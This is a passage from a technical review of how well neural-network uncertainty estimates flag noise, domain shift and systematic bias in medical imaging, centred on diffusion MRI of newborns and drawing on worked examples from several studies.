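- Mean diffusivity (MD) is the average of the three rates.
- Fractional anisotropy (FA) measures how much the rates differ.

FA = √(3/2) · √[(d₁ − MD)² + (d₂ − MD)² + (d₃ − MD)²] / √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²)

FA is 0 when water moves equally in all directions and 1 when it moves along a single line. If the three diffusion rates are 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1 thousandths of a square millimetre per second, MD is 1.3 and FA is 0.20. If they are 1.7, 0.3 and 0.3, MD is 0.77 and FA is 0.80. Researchers use FA in the major nerve tracts as a marker of development and degeneration. The model allows for only one main fibre direction in a voxel, so it misrepresents voxels where fibre bundles cross, however good the scan is.

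The newborn scans came from the developing Human Connectome Project, which *The Developing Human Connectome Project Neonatal Data Release* (Edwards, Rueckert and colleagues, 2022) describes. Nearly all the babies slept naturally in the scanner, and the operators stopped if one woke up, so a shorter scan would be useful. The full diffusion scan had 300 measurements and took 19 minutes. At 3.8 seconds each, the 88 measurements that Karimi and colleagues used would take 5.6 minutes, and a network that needs only six would reduce that to 23 seconds.

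Karimi and colleagues used 100 scans to train their network, setting aside 15 of them to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 40 others. The babies in these scans were all 40 to 46 weeks old. They call this gestational age, but it must be the age at the scan, counted from the mother's last period, because the latest birth in the collection was at 43 weeks and a day. The reference for each voxel was a classical least-squares fit of the tensor to all 88 measurements with a b-value of 1000. They then tested how closely the network and the classical method matched that reference using only 30, 15 or 6 of those measurements.

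### The network and its two uncertainties

The network has two branches. One estimates the tensor from blocks of 48 × 48 × 48 voxels, since information from neighbouring voxels makes the estimates more accurate. The other computes a number u for each voxel from that voxel's own measurements. The loss for one voxel is

L = Σⱼ |yⱼ − ŷⱼ| / exp(u) + λu

where yⱼ are the six numbers in the reference tensor, ŷⱼ are the network's estimates and λ is a constant. To see what u learns, let A be the expected sum of the six absolute errors for a given signal. The average loss is then A exp(−u) + λu. Its slope with respect to u is −A exp(−u) + λ, which is zero when exp(u) = A/λ. Karimi and colleagues set λ to 1, so the best value of exp(u) is the expected sum of the absolute errors.

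With λ = 6, this would be the likelihood loss for errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. The best exp(u) would then be the average error per number. Using λ = 1 instead makes the best exp(u) six times as large but does not change which voxels have the highest values.

Karimi and colleagues use u as the data uncertainty, and they separated the branches so that u would depend only on the signal in the voxel. The separation is incomplete, because the branch that predicts u is trained on the errors of the main branch. The network also predicts only one u for FA, MD and direction, although these can go wrong separately. If all six tensor numbers are 20% too high, for example, MD is 20% too high but FA and the direction are correct.

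To estimate model uncertainty, the study ran each scan through the network 100 times with dropout in all layers of the main branch, which gave 100 tensors per voxel. The uncertainties of FA and MD are the standard deviations of their 100 values. The uncertainty of direction is the angle around the average direction within which 95% of the runs fall. To score a whole scan, the study averaged the uncertainty over the entire brain.

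### Accuracy and calibration

The classical method can also estimate uncertainty, using the wild bootstrap. This procedure fits the tensor, randomly changes the differences between the fit and the measurements, and fits again. Karimi and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times per scan and measured the spread of the results. They then corrected both methods' uncertainties with isotonic regression.

The table shows average errors against the reference, with MD in 10⁻³ mm²/s. The last three columns instead give the area under the coverage-width curve, where higher is better.

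| Measurements | Method | FA error | MD error | Direction error | Area, FA | Area, MD | Area, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Classical | 0.038 | 0.042 | 17.8° | 0.834 | 0.444 | 0.874 |
| 30 | Network | 0.036 | 0.045 | 16.4° | 0.810 | 0.429 | 0.853 |
| 6 | Classical | 0.111 | 0.079 | 33.4° | 0.732 | 0.246 | 0.771 |
| 6 | Network | 0.045 | 0.056 | 21.5° | 0.783 | 0.328 | 0.800 |

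With six measurements, the network was far more accurate than the classical fit. With 30, their accuracy was similar, and the classical fit was slightly better for MD. The comparison may also favour the classical fit, because the same kind of fit produced the reference.

The bootstrap gave better uncertainties with 30 measurements, and the network gave better ones with six. All the differences in area are smaller than the standard deviation between scans, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.14. The bootstrap is also at a disadvantage with six measurements. It relies on differences between the fitted tensor and the data, and there are almost none when a tensor with six unknowns is fitted to six measurements.

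The same method has the better calibration error (ENCE) in each comparison. ENCE is 76 to 131 times smaller for MD than for FA, which Karimi and colleagues attribute to the smaller scale of MD. But their formula divides by the predicted uncertainty, so the scale should cancel out, and it is safer not to compare ENCE between quantities. Measured by area, the uncertainty for MD is clearly the worst of the three, although the study reports no score for a constant uncertainty to compare it with.

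### High uncertainty where FA is high

Dropout uncertainty for FA was highest where FA itself was high, mainly in the major nerve tracts. Karimi and colleagues then sorted the voxels of a test scan by their reference FA and plotted the errors of the network and the classical fit. The network's average error was much smaller than the classical fit's over the whole brain, but larger in voxels with high FA. They saw very similar results in all the test scans and with a few other network designs.

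This is a serious fault in a network meant to measure major tracts, and the uncertainty map did flag the right places. But the map alone could not have shown that the errors there were systematic, or whether FA was too high or too low. The plots that showed this could not have been made without the reference.

The uncertainty may also have been high for a reason unrelated to the errors. Dropout tends to give a larger spread to larger outputs. The last layer of a network adds up contributions from many units. Suppose 100 units each contribute 0.004 to an output of 0.4. Dropout switches off about half of them at random and doubles the rest, which keeps the average at 0.4 but gives a standard deviation of √100 × 0.004 = 0.04. In another voxel, every unit contributes twice as much, so the output is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.08. The spread has doubled even if both outputs are exactly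 right. In general, if dropout keeps a share k of the units and their contributions are cᵢ, the variance is

[(1 − k) / k] Σ cᵢ²

The true answer does not appear in this formula.

The argument needs another step for FA, because the network outputs a tensor and FA depends only on the tensor's shape. If dropout made the whole tensor larger or smaller, FA would not change. But a tensor is the sum of a round part, equal in all directions, and a stretched part that holds the differences between directions. If dropout varies the size of the stretched part by a small fraction r and leaves the round part alone, the standard deviation of FA is approximately

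r · FA · (1 − ⅔ FA²)

With r = 10%, this is 0.019 at an FA of 0.2, 0.036 at 0.4 and 0.046 at 0.8. The major tracts would then have the highest uncertainty however well the network measured them.

The results do not settle which explanation is right. The dropout uncertainty for MD was highest in the fluid around the brain, where MD is highest, as expected if this uncertainty grows with the size of the output. But the bootstrap uncertainty was also higher there, and the bootstrap does not switch off any units, so MD may really be harder to measure in fluid. For FA, the bootstrap showed no clear pattern. Karimi and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would take voxels with the same estimated FA and check whether those with larger spread have larger errors.

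### Younger newborns and older children

To test domain shift, Karimi and colleagues applied the network to 48 scans of babies aged 29 to 36 weeks. The brain changes quickly at that age, but the errors grew only a little. With six measurements, the FA error rose from 0.045 to 0.049 and the direction error from 21.5° to 22.7°. The FA error with 15 measurements rose the most, from 0.041 to 0.054, almost the same as the classical fit's 0.055. With 30 measurements, the classical fit was more accurate for FA.

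The researchers also tested the network on 25 scans of people aged 9 to 20 from the Pediatric Imaging, Neurocognition, and Genetics (PING) study. The network did very poorly, with an FA error of 0.093 and a direction error of 30.5°. Its MD error was 0.318, nearly six times its MD error in newborns.

In both groups, scans with higher dropout uncertainty tended to have larger errors. The table gives the correlations between the two scan averages.

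| Group | FA | MD | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 younger newborns | 0.376 | 0.591 | 0.868 |
| 25 older children and adolescents | 0.677 | 0.923 | 0.592 |

The best indicator was direction in the newborns and MD in the older group, so a hospital could not choose one in advance from these results. The estimates are also imprecise, since a correlation of 0.592 from 25 scans has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.80. The high correlation for direction in newborns may partly reflect brain maturity. Younger brains have lower FA, and when diffusion is nearly equal in all directions, the main direction has both a large error and a large spread. The average FA of the scan might have predicted the error as well.

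For flagging scans, the more important result is that FA and MD uncertainty completely separated the older group from the training scans. A threshold between the two groups would have caught all 25 older scans without a false alarm, which is an AUROC of 1. This was an easy case, though, because a hospital already knows whether a patient is a newborn or a teenager. Dropout predictions may also vary less on scans that the network has trained on, so the 40 newborns held out for testing would have been a fairer comparison group. Karimi and colleagues report no detection rate for the younger newborns, on whose scans the errors were much smaller.

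They write that age was the only domain shift they considered, but the older children's scans also differed in other ways. *Dyslexia and language impairment associated genetic markers influence cortical thickness*, which used the same collection, gives the collection's diffusion protocol and reports 12 scanners at ten sites. The scanners came from three manufacturers, according to *Sample composition alters associations between age and brain structure*.

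| | Newborns | Older children and adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | One Philips scanner in London | 12 scanners from Siemens, GE and Philips |
| Time between excitation and signal (echo time) | 90 ms | 83 ms |
| Time between repetitions | 3.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Slices | 3 mm, overlapping by 1.5 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Measurements for the reference | 88 | 30 |

The result is therefore evidence that dropout uncertainty can detect a large combined change in age, scanner and protocol, but it does not show which of these raised the uncertainty. Some of the measured error may also come from the older group's reference, which was based on only 30 measurements. In newborns, a classical fit to 30 measurements differed from the fit to 88 by 17.8° on average.

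Scanner differences affect tensor measurements even between babies of similar age. *Harmonization mitigates diffusion MRI scanner effects in infancy* (McMaster, Rudravaram and colleagues, 2026) compared 437 infants under about ten weeks old on six scanner models, with protocols that the sites had tried to match. It tested four measures, including FA, in 67 nerve bundles. Of the 268 tests, 221 showed a significant difference between scanner models. After a statistical correction for the scanner, none did, but a large drop was to be expected because the correction equalises the averages of the same scans that were then tested. The differences before the correction came from conventional tensor fits, so a neural network did not cause them.

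### Added noise

For the noise test, Karimi and colleagues added artificial noise to newborn scans and recorded the data uncertainty u. In all three babies they show, u rose steadily with the noise, as a noise warning should, and the errors in FA, MD and direction rose with it. The experiment changed the noise without changing the patient or scanner, but three babies are too few to show whether one threshold would work for different patients.

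The noise is described as Rician in the main text but Gaussian in the figure caption. The main text gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 to 35 decibels, which would normally mean a signal 10 to 56 times as strong as the noise. Gaussian noise averages to zero, but Rician noise, which is typical of MRI, raises weak signals on average. Since a stronger signal implies slower diffusion, Rician noise would lower the estimated MD as well as scatter it. If the noise was Rician, the errors in the experiment might therefore have included a bias.

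Karimi and colleagues do not report what happened to the dropout uncertainty as they added noise, or to u in the older children. Either could have risen, so the results do not show that u is specific to noise or that dropout uncertainty is specific to domain shift. If a hospital saw both rise, it could not tell from this study whether to repeat the scan or stop using the network for that type of patient.

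A noise warning is useful because a network's estimates may not become more scattered on poor scans. *Diffusion MRI with Machine Learning*, a later review by Karimi and Warfield (2024), describes earlier findings that machine-learning methods give deceptively precise estimates from noisy data. Classical fits, by contrast, become visibly more variable as the noise increases. In simulations where the training data covered only healthy tissue, estimates for abnormal tissue were also precise but inaccurate.

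### Later tests in infants

Since 2021, a group that includes Karimi has measured how much accuracy networks lose when the age or site changes. The networks estimate a fibre orientation distribution, which can show several fibre directions in one voxel. These studies did not test uncertainty as a warning.

The effect of age varied between collections of newborn scans. *Cross-Age and Cross-Site Domain Shift Impacts* (Lin, Gholipour and colleagues, 2023) split newborns into a group aged 27 to 35 weeks and another aged 40 to 44 weeks. A network trained on the older group did noticeably worse on the younger one. Age had less effect in another collection of babies, whose white matter was changing more slowly.

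Lin, Kebiri and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for fODF Estimation in Infant Brains*, found the opposite asymmetry with three types of network. Networks trained on newborns of 41 to 45 weeks lost little accuracy when tested on those of 33 to 38 weeks, but networks trained on the younger group lost a lot when tested on the older one, especially where two fibre bundles cross. The 2025 study deserves more weight because it tested 55 babies in each age group, while the earlier one tested ten. But the earlier study's younger group included babies who were much more premature, so each result could be right for its own age range. Karimi and colleagues trained on older newborns and tested on younger ones, which the 2025 results suggest is the easier direction.

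The choice of reference also changes the apparent size of a shift. Lin, Kebiri and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth effects in learning-based fiber orientation distribution estimation in neonatal brains*, trained networks on two different classical reconstructions of the same scans. They also trained networks on either younger or older newborns and tested both on younger ones. For voxels with two fibre directions, agreement with one reference was about 28% after training on the younger group and 18% after training on the older. With the other reference, the figures were 55% and 50%. The references themselves differ in anatomy, with several fibre directions in 23% of voxels in one and 61% in the other. Earlier research puts the share above 60%.

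Changing the site reduced performance more. In the 2025 study, Lin and colleagues trained networks on the London newborns and tested them on babies aged 2 to 24 months, who were scanned on a Siemens machine with a different protocol. They scored similarity to the reference on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Networks trained on the older babies' dataset scored about 0.90 to 0.96, while the London-trained networks scored 0.77 to 0.83 with six measurements. As in the PING test, age, scanner and protocol all changed together.

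Two remedies recovered part of the loss using one to ten scans from the new site. Matching the average and variance of the new signals to those of the old ones significantly improved 325 of 336 comparisons. Further training on the new scans improved 324 and usually helped more, but it needs a reference for each of those scans. In this collection, that meant a research protocol with about 150 measurements.

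## Detecting noise in the input

Noise is easier to detect than bias or domain shift. Training scans vary in quality, so a network can learn that grainy scans tend to lead to larger errors. Researchers can also add noise to a clean scan without changing the patient, the scanner or the correct answer, then check whether the predicted uncertainty rises. For tissue measurements, they can compare the predicted uncertainty with the smallest error that is theoretically possible at a given noise level, but there is no such figure for bias or domain shift.

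### The smallest error that noise allows

The Cramér-Rao bound is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. Suppose several signals S_i depend on one unknown quantity θ, and each has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Then

Var(estimate of θ) ≥ σ² / Σ (∂S_i/∂θ)²

The derivative ∂S_i/∂θ is how much a signal changes when θ changes. If the signals change a lot compared with the noise, the limit is low and a precise estimate is possible. With several unknowns, the sum becomes a matrix, and the limit for each unknown is usually higher because a change in one of the others could explain part of the same signal.

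Take the diffusion coefficient D, here a single rate that ignores direction. The simplest measurement uses one signal without diffusion weighting (b = 0) and one at b = 1000 s/mm²:

D = ln(S₀ / S₁₀₀₀) / 1000

If D is 0.001 mm²/s, the second signal is 37% as strong as the first. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the first is 20, so the noise is 5% of its strength. The same noise is 13.6% of the weaker signal. A small percentage error in a signal becomes an error of the same size in its logarithm, so the standard deviation of D is

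σ_D = √(0.05² + 0.136²) / 1000 = 0.000145 mm²/s

At an SNR of 40, both percentages halve and σ_D falls to 0.000072. This method, called error propagation, gives the same figure here as the Cramér-Rao bound because there are two signals and two unknowns, S₀ and D. If S₀ were known exactly, the bound at an SNR of 20 would be slightly lower, at 0.000136.

Networks can come close to this kind of limit. *Imaging at the quantum limit with convolutional neural networks* (2025), an optics paper, tested a network that reconstructs wave patterns from limited light. The theoretical limit on the total variance was 3.1 for a pattern with three unknowns and 11.9 for one with eleven, and the network's squared error followed these limits. Training on a wider range of brightness reduced the error in bright images but increased it in dim ones, so training on many noise levels can make a network less accurate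 at some of them.

### Checking a network against the limit

To check a network's data uncertainty, developers can simulate thousands of signal pairs with D = 0.001 and an SNR of 20. An unbiased network should predict an uncertainty of at least 0.000145. If its estimates are as precise as the noise allows, the predicted uncertainty should be close to this minimum and halve when the SNR doubles. A much higher prediction means that the network either estimates D inaccurately or overstates its uncertainty.

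A lower prediction is not always overconfidence, because the bound does not apply to biased estimates. Suppose the diffusion coefficients in the training data follow a bell curve with an average of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0002. The network can reduce its average error by pulling noisy estimates towards 0.001. The uncertainty u of the best such estimate is approximately

1/u² = 1/σ_D² + 1/0.0002²

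| SNR | Limit for an unbiased estimate (10⁻³ mm²/s) | Best estimate that uses the training average (10⁻³ mm²/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 0.145 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.290 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.189 |

When the SNR drops from 10 to 5, the noise doubles but the best network's uncertainty rises by only 15%. This uncertainty can never exceed 0.0002, the spread of the target values in the training data. A flag based on it would therefore distinguish slightly noisy scans from moderately noisy ones more easily than very noisy scans from extremely noisy ones.

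The formula for σ_D fails when the signal is very weak. At an SNR of 3, the two true signals are 3 and 1.10 times the noise, but the recorded signals would average 3.17 and 1.61 times the noise. This is the effect of Rician noise, which arises because MRI scanners usually record the size of a signal without its sign. Those averages give a D of 0.00068, about a third too low. The formula predicts a scatter of 0.00097 around the correct D and has no term for this shift. If both signals were pure noise, D would average zero with a scatter of about 0.0009 however strong the noise was, while the formula's σ_D would keep growing with the noise.

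### Predicting the scatter in real scans

S₀ and D always fit two signals exactly, just as a tensor fits six measurements, so a network has to infer the noise from something else, such as the variation between neighbouring voxels. In *Deep-learned estimation of uncertainty in measurements of apparent diffusion coefficient*, Zormpas-Petridis, Tunariu and colleagues (2022) trained a network to do this for cancer patients. Doctors can use changes in the diffusion coefficient to judge whether a treatment is working, but only if they know how much the coefficient varies by chance.

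Scanners normally repeat each measurement several times, average the images and discard the originals. For this study, the researchers kept the originals, which gave 9 images per b-value for each of 16 patients with prostate cancer, and 12 per b-value for each of 28 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. They used the scatter between these images to calculate a reference standard deviation of D for every voxel. The network received only maps made from the averaged images and learned to predict that standard deviation, even when the maps came from just two b-values.

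In diseased tissue, the average prediction differed from the reference by 4.3% for prostate cancer and 3.7% for mesothelioma. The voxel-by-voxel correlations were between 0.73 and 0.85. This is good evidence that a network can learn the size of real measurement noise, although the prostate result comes from only three test patients. The reference also covers only the scatter within one examination, so a doctor comparing scans from different days would have to allow for other differences, such as the patient's position.

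The noise estimate was sensitive to domain shift. Zormpas-Petridis and colleagues applied the prostate network to the mesothelioma scans, which used a different protocol. Its average error was 35 millionths of a mm²/s, about three times the 11.4 of a network trained on mesothelioma scans. It overestimated the uncertainty in fluid around the lungs, which the prostate patients' scans may not have included. Retraining with scans from one mesothelioma patient cut the error to 14.7, and using six patients cut it to 12.3.

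In simulations of other diffusion measurements, Casali and colleagues found that data uncertainty fell as the SNR rose, consistent with the noise test on newborns' brains. Data uncertainty was also much larger than model uncertainty.

### Outlines under added noise and blur

There is no simple formula for the smallest possible error in a tumour outline, so researchers degrade images and test whether the network's uncertainty identifies the ones it outlines badly. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, did this with 60 simulated MRI scans of brain tumours. They trained a network on 42 of the simulated patients, then degraded test images in eight ways. They ran the network on each slice 30 times with dropout and measured uncertainty as the average entropy over all the slice's pixels. They counted a slice as a failure if its Dice index, which measures overlap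 with the true outline, was below 0.65.

The table covers 120 slices with tumours at the middle of five strengths of degradation. It leaves out two kinds that caused no failures.

| Degradation | Average Dice index | AUROC for failing slices |
|---|---|---|
| Altered contrast | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Missing patches | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
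| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

With Gaussian noise, a failing slice had higher uncertainty than a successful one 84.3% of the time. With blur, low resolution or missing patches, failing slices usually had lower uncertainty, so flagging slices with high uncertainty would have done worse than guessing. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal caution that the milder degradations caused too few failures for a reliable result. Their scoring method may also have contributed, because a plain average of entropy gives small tumours low scores even when a slight blur has ruined their outlines. Dividing the entropy by the length of the outline, as Christensen and colleagues did for lung nodules, might help.

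They did not measure uncertainty at the two highest noise strengths, where a warning would matter most. In a separate test without dropout on all 400 test slices, the network's average Dice index was 0.486 at the middle noise strength and 0.089 at the highest.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested a warning that ranks the pixels within an image rather than whole slices. The network outlines blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and the test used real photographs with artificial noise and blur.

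| Degradation | Dice index | AUROC for wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Mild noise and blur | 0.517 | 0.648 |
| Strong noise and blur, and low resolution | 0.186 | 0.655 |

The uncertainty still contained some information after the outlines had become useless, but it was much worse at locating the errors. If a reviewer took over the most uncertain quarter of the pixels, the error rate in the rest would fall by 45.6% in the original photographs but by only 7.9% after mild degradation. The exact drop in AUROC is doubtful because Maganti gives two values for 30 runs with dropout on the original photographs, 0.722 in one table and 0.838 in another. This difference is as large as the effect of the degradation.

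### Separate noise and model terms in image restoration

Some networks produce a better image instead of a measurement or an outline. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a GPU- and time-efficient pseudo-3D network*, trained one to sharpen low-resolution brain MRI. For each pixel it outputs an estimate and three other numbers, ν, α and β, from which they calculate the two kinds of uncertainty in a single run:

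data uncertainty = β / (α − 1)

model uncertainty = β / [ν(α − 1)]

Data uncertainty was spread across the whole image and was especially high in the background, which contains mostly noise. Model uncertainty was highest around anatomical structures, in the same places as the errors. Its average over a slice also predicted the slice's image quality, with an R² above 0.8 for two standard measures. In 40 further patients, about 94% of the values for one measure and 96% for the other fell within the 95% prediction intervals. For this task, a hospital looking for badly restored slices would do better to use model uncertainty than data uncertainty.

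The model uncertainty is the data uncertainty divided by ν, so the two terms are not independent measurements. When Li and colleagues applied the network to scans from another collection, made with a different scanner and larger voxels, the data uncertainty was higher across the whole image. They attribute this to the mismatch with the training data. The new scans also had different noise, so the test cannot separate the two possible causes.

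Even a good noise term predicts the typical size of an error, not the error in each pixel, so an uncertainty map can identify an unreliable region but not the individual wrong pixels. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reports a correlation of roughly 90% between uncertainty and error in brain images reconstructed from a quarter or less of the usual data, measured on blurred maps. Without the blurring, which evens out random differences between pixels, the correlation was 39%.

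### Degraded PET and CT scans

PET scans show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. Schott (2025), in *Advances in Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Analysis*, added Gaussian noise to the PET images of 59 patients with neuroendocrine tumours that had spread, then tested whether the network's uncertainty about a lesion's outline could distinguish the noisy images from the originals.

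Schott compared four ways to estimate uncertainty: the entropy of a single network, 50 runs of dropout, an ensemble of three networks, and test-time augmentation. Test-time augmentation runs one network on several altered copies of a scan, here eight mirrored versions, and uses the spread of its answers as the uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC at three strengths of noise.

| Method | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
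|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Mirrored copies | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

All four methods detected strong noise fairly well and weak noise poorly. Even an AUROC of 0.90 can mean many false alarms. With a threshold set to flag 95% of the lesions in the noisiest images, the mirrored-copies method would also have flagged 41% of the same lesions in the original images. With a threshold set to flag 95% of the lesions in images with weak noise, it would have flagged 86% of them in the originals.

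The test included only lesions that the network still outlined at every strength of noise. Missing a lesion entirely is a worse failure than outlining it poorly, but it leaves no outline whose uncertainty could be flagged. An earlier test on liver CT gives an idea of how often this happens. In *Uncertainty quantification via localized gradients for deep learning-based medical image assessments*, Schott, Pinchuk and colleagues (2024) started with 94 outlined lesions but could follow only 62 through every strength of added noise and 29 through every strength of blur. A hospital would therefore need a warning for the whole scan as well as for each lesion.

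That work introduced a score based on how strongly a lesion's predicted probabilities depend on the network's parameters. From the original scans to the most degraded ones, the score rose by a median of 33% with noise and 62% with blur, compared with 2% and 3% for a score based on the probabilities alone. These percentages do not show which score is the better flag, since a small rise can be easy to detect if the score otherwise varies little.

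Schott and colleagues also compared real scans of different quality by matching 43 liver lesions between diagnostic CT and the lower-quality CT that accompanies a PET scan. The new score was significantly higher on the poorer scans, while two scores based on probabilities showed no significant difference. This comparison is closer to hospital practice than adding noise to scans, but the scans were typically four months apart and only the diagnostic ones were selected for their contrast enhancement. Noise may therefore explain only part of the difference. The network outlined 158 lesions on the diagnostic scans and 78 on the others, which again left many lesions without a pair.

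Evidence from PET/CT is still narrow. When Biswas, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models*, they knew of only one earlier study of uncertainty for this widely used type of network on whole-body PET/CT. That study, by Schott, covered only one tracer and one type of lesion.

### What breaks the warning

When noise is stronger than any in the training data, the predicted uncertainty might keep rising, level off or fall. Maganti's network trained on rotated, flipped and brightened photographs but not on ones with added noise, which may be why even mild degradation affected it so badly. Schott's PET/CT network did train with added noise. Developers can do the same to widen the range of noise in the training data, but they should then test the uncertainty at noise levels beyond that range.

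Detection also depends on the type of noise. A network trained on Gaussian noise has not been trained to treat the raised signals in a weak MRI scan as noise. In the example with an SNR of 3, the estimate is biased, and putting the average recorded signals into the error formula gives an uncertainty of 0.0007, which is lower than the 0.00097 for the true signals. Most of the tests above added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel, but in real PET images the noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels after reconstruction, so it can form blobs that resemble small lesions.

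Denoising can make an image look less noisy but still leave errors in it. Suppose a program smooths a diffusion map by averaging each voxel with its eight neighbours in the slice. If the noise is independent between voxels, the scatter falls to a third, from 0.000145 to 0.000048. But if one voxel contains a lesion with a true value of 0.0007 and the surrounding tissue is at 0.001, the smoothed value is about 0.00097, so the error is more than five times the remaining scatter. A network that estimates noise from graininess would rate this map as good.

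A network that measures tissue can also hide uncertainty by smoothing its own output. In *Multiparameter Uncertainty Mapping in Quantitative Molecular MRI using a Physics-Structured Variational Autoencoder* (2026), a network mapped the rate at which hydrogen nuclei move between large molecules and water. The map looked smooth, so its visible noise understated the uncertainty. Drawing random values from the predicted distribution in each voxel restored the missing variation. When a separate program does the denoising, a hospital could instead compute the warning from the original image, if the scanner keeps it and the network trained on images of that kind.

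## Detecting systematic bias

A network's predicted uncertainty can be correct for its training population even when its estimates are always too low, or always too high, for patients with unusual values. Better calibration would not fix this, because a biased network can minimize an ordinary training loss.

### How a correct uncertainty can miss a bias

Suppose a network measures a tissue property whose true value y varies between patients. In the training data, y follows a bell curve with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Each scan gives a measurement m, which is y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The network could simply return m, which is right on average for every patient. But it can make its squared error smaller by moving each answer towards 0.30. If it keeps a share w of the measured deviation from the average, its estimate is

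μ = 0.30 + w (m − 0.30)

and its average squared error over the training population is

(1 − w)² × 0.10² + w² × 0.05²

The left-hand term comes from bias and the right-hand term from noise. With w = 1 there is no bias and the total is 0.0025. The total is lowest at w = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.8, where the terms are 0.0004 and 0.0016, for a total of 0.0020. The trained network therefore keeps 80% of the measured deviation, and its correct uncertainty is √0.0020, or 0.045. This uncertainty is the same for every patient because it depends only on the noise and the spread of the training values.

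For a patient whose true value is 0.60, the measurements average 0.60, so the estimates average 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.54, a bias of −0.06. The table compares this patient with more typical ones. The typical error combines the bias with the scatter of the estimates, which is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for every patient.

| True value | Average estimate | Bias | Typical error | Reported uncertainty | Coverage of ±2σ |
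|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 97% |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 89% |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.06 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 77% |

The reported uncertainty is exactly right on average, but it is slightly too large for a typical patient and much too small for an unusual one. Only about one patient in 740 has a true value of 0.60 or more, so a calibration test would include very few such patients.

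Calibration holds even among patients who receive the same estimate. Those with an estimate of 0.54 have true values that average 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.045, because many have lower true values and noise raised their measurements. Calibration fails when patients are grouped by their true value. If a disease raises the property to 0.60, the network underestimates it in patients with that disease, and the average difference from healthy tissue appears to be 0.24 instead of 0.30.

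An ensemble does not reveal the bias, because every network trained on these data would learn a w close to 0.8. More noise increases the bias much more than the uncertainty. If the noise doubles to 0.10, w falls to 0.5 and the patient's average estimate falls to 0.45. The bias grows from −0.06 to −0.15, but the reported uncertainty grows only from 0.045 to 0.071. The scatter between repeated estimates, which makes a map look noisy, rises only from 0.040 to 0.050.

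### When the uncertainty does rise

A network's predicted variance can reveal bias when the network is too simple to fit the data in a region with plenty of training examples. The variance then increases to include the error from the poor fit, as in the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues. This increase does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low, or how much of the variance is due to noise. Developers can find out by averaging the signed errors on held-out cases from that region.

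Rare values can also make different versions of a network disagree, because few training examples constrain the answers. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, found a pattern like this in a network that grades breast density. They ran it 100 times with dropout and measured the variance of its output. The variance averaged 0.0050 for extremely dense breasts and 0.0043 for fatty ones, the two rare grades (together 18% of cases), compared with 0.0033 and 0.0034 for the two common grades. They did not report whether the network's answers for the rare grades were biased.

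Such disagreement is a reason to look for bias, but it does not measure it. In the study of newborns, dropout uncertainty was high where the network made large errors in voxels with high FA, but that uncertainty may simply have grown with the size of the output.

### Precise estimates that are wrong

The pull towards common values has a large effect in diffusion MRI. In *Training data distribution significantly impacts the estimation of tissue microstructure*, Gyori, Palombo and colleagues (2021) trained networks to estimate the share of a voxel taken up by thin cylinders representing nerve fibres, and the speed of diffusion along them. They trained one network on simulated signals with values typical of five healthy volunteers, another on values spread evenly over the whole plausible range, and a third on a mixture of the two. They tested the networks on 441 combinations of true values,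 with 10,000 noisy signals for each at an SNR of 25. The table gives the results for the fibre share.

| Method | Average size of bias | Average scatter | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fit | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Network trained on evenly spread values | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| Network trained on the mixture | 0.037 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| Network trained on healthy values | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

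The network trained on healthy values had less than half the scatter of the conventional fit but more than three times its bias. The comparison puts this network at a disadvantage because it gives rare combinations of values the same weight as common ones, but patients with a disease may have those rare combinations.

The network's estimates were biased towards common healthy values even when the signals contained no noise, so noise was not the only cause. In the simple example above, w would be 1 without noise and the bias would disappear. The remaining bias probably arose because the network was trained on too few examples from the rest of the range.

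Gyori and colleagues also simulated a brain with a small patch of abnormal tissue, whose values resembled normal white matter in older people. At an SNR of 25, all the methods estimated the patch accurately. At an SNR of 5, none of them showed it. The conventional map was obviously noisy, but the networks' maps were smooth and looked convincing. Estimates for other kinds of abnormal tissue were less affected. Values typical of multiple sclerosis lesions were estimated fairly accurately even at the lower SNR, except for the diffusion speed given by the network trained on evenly spread values.

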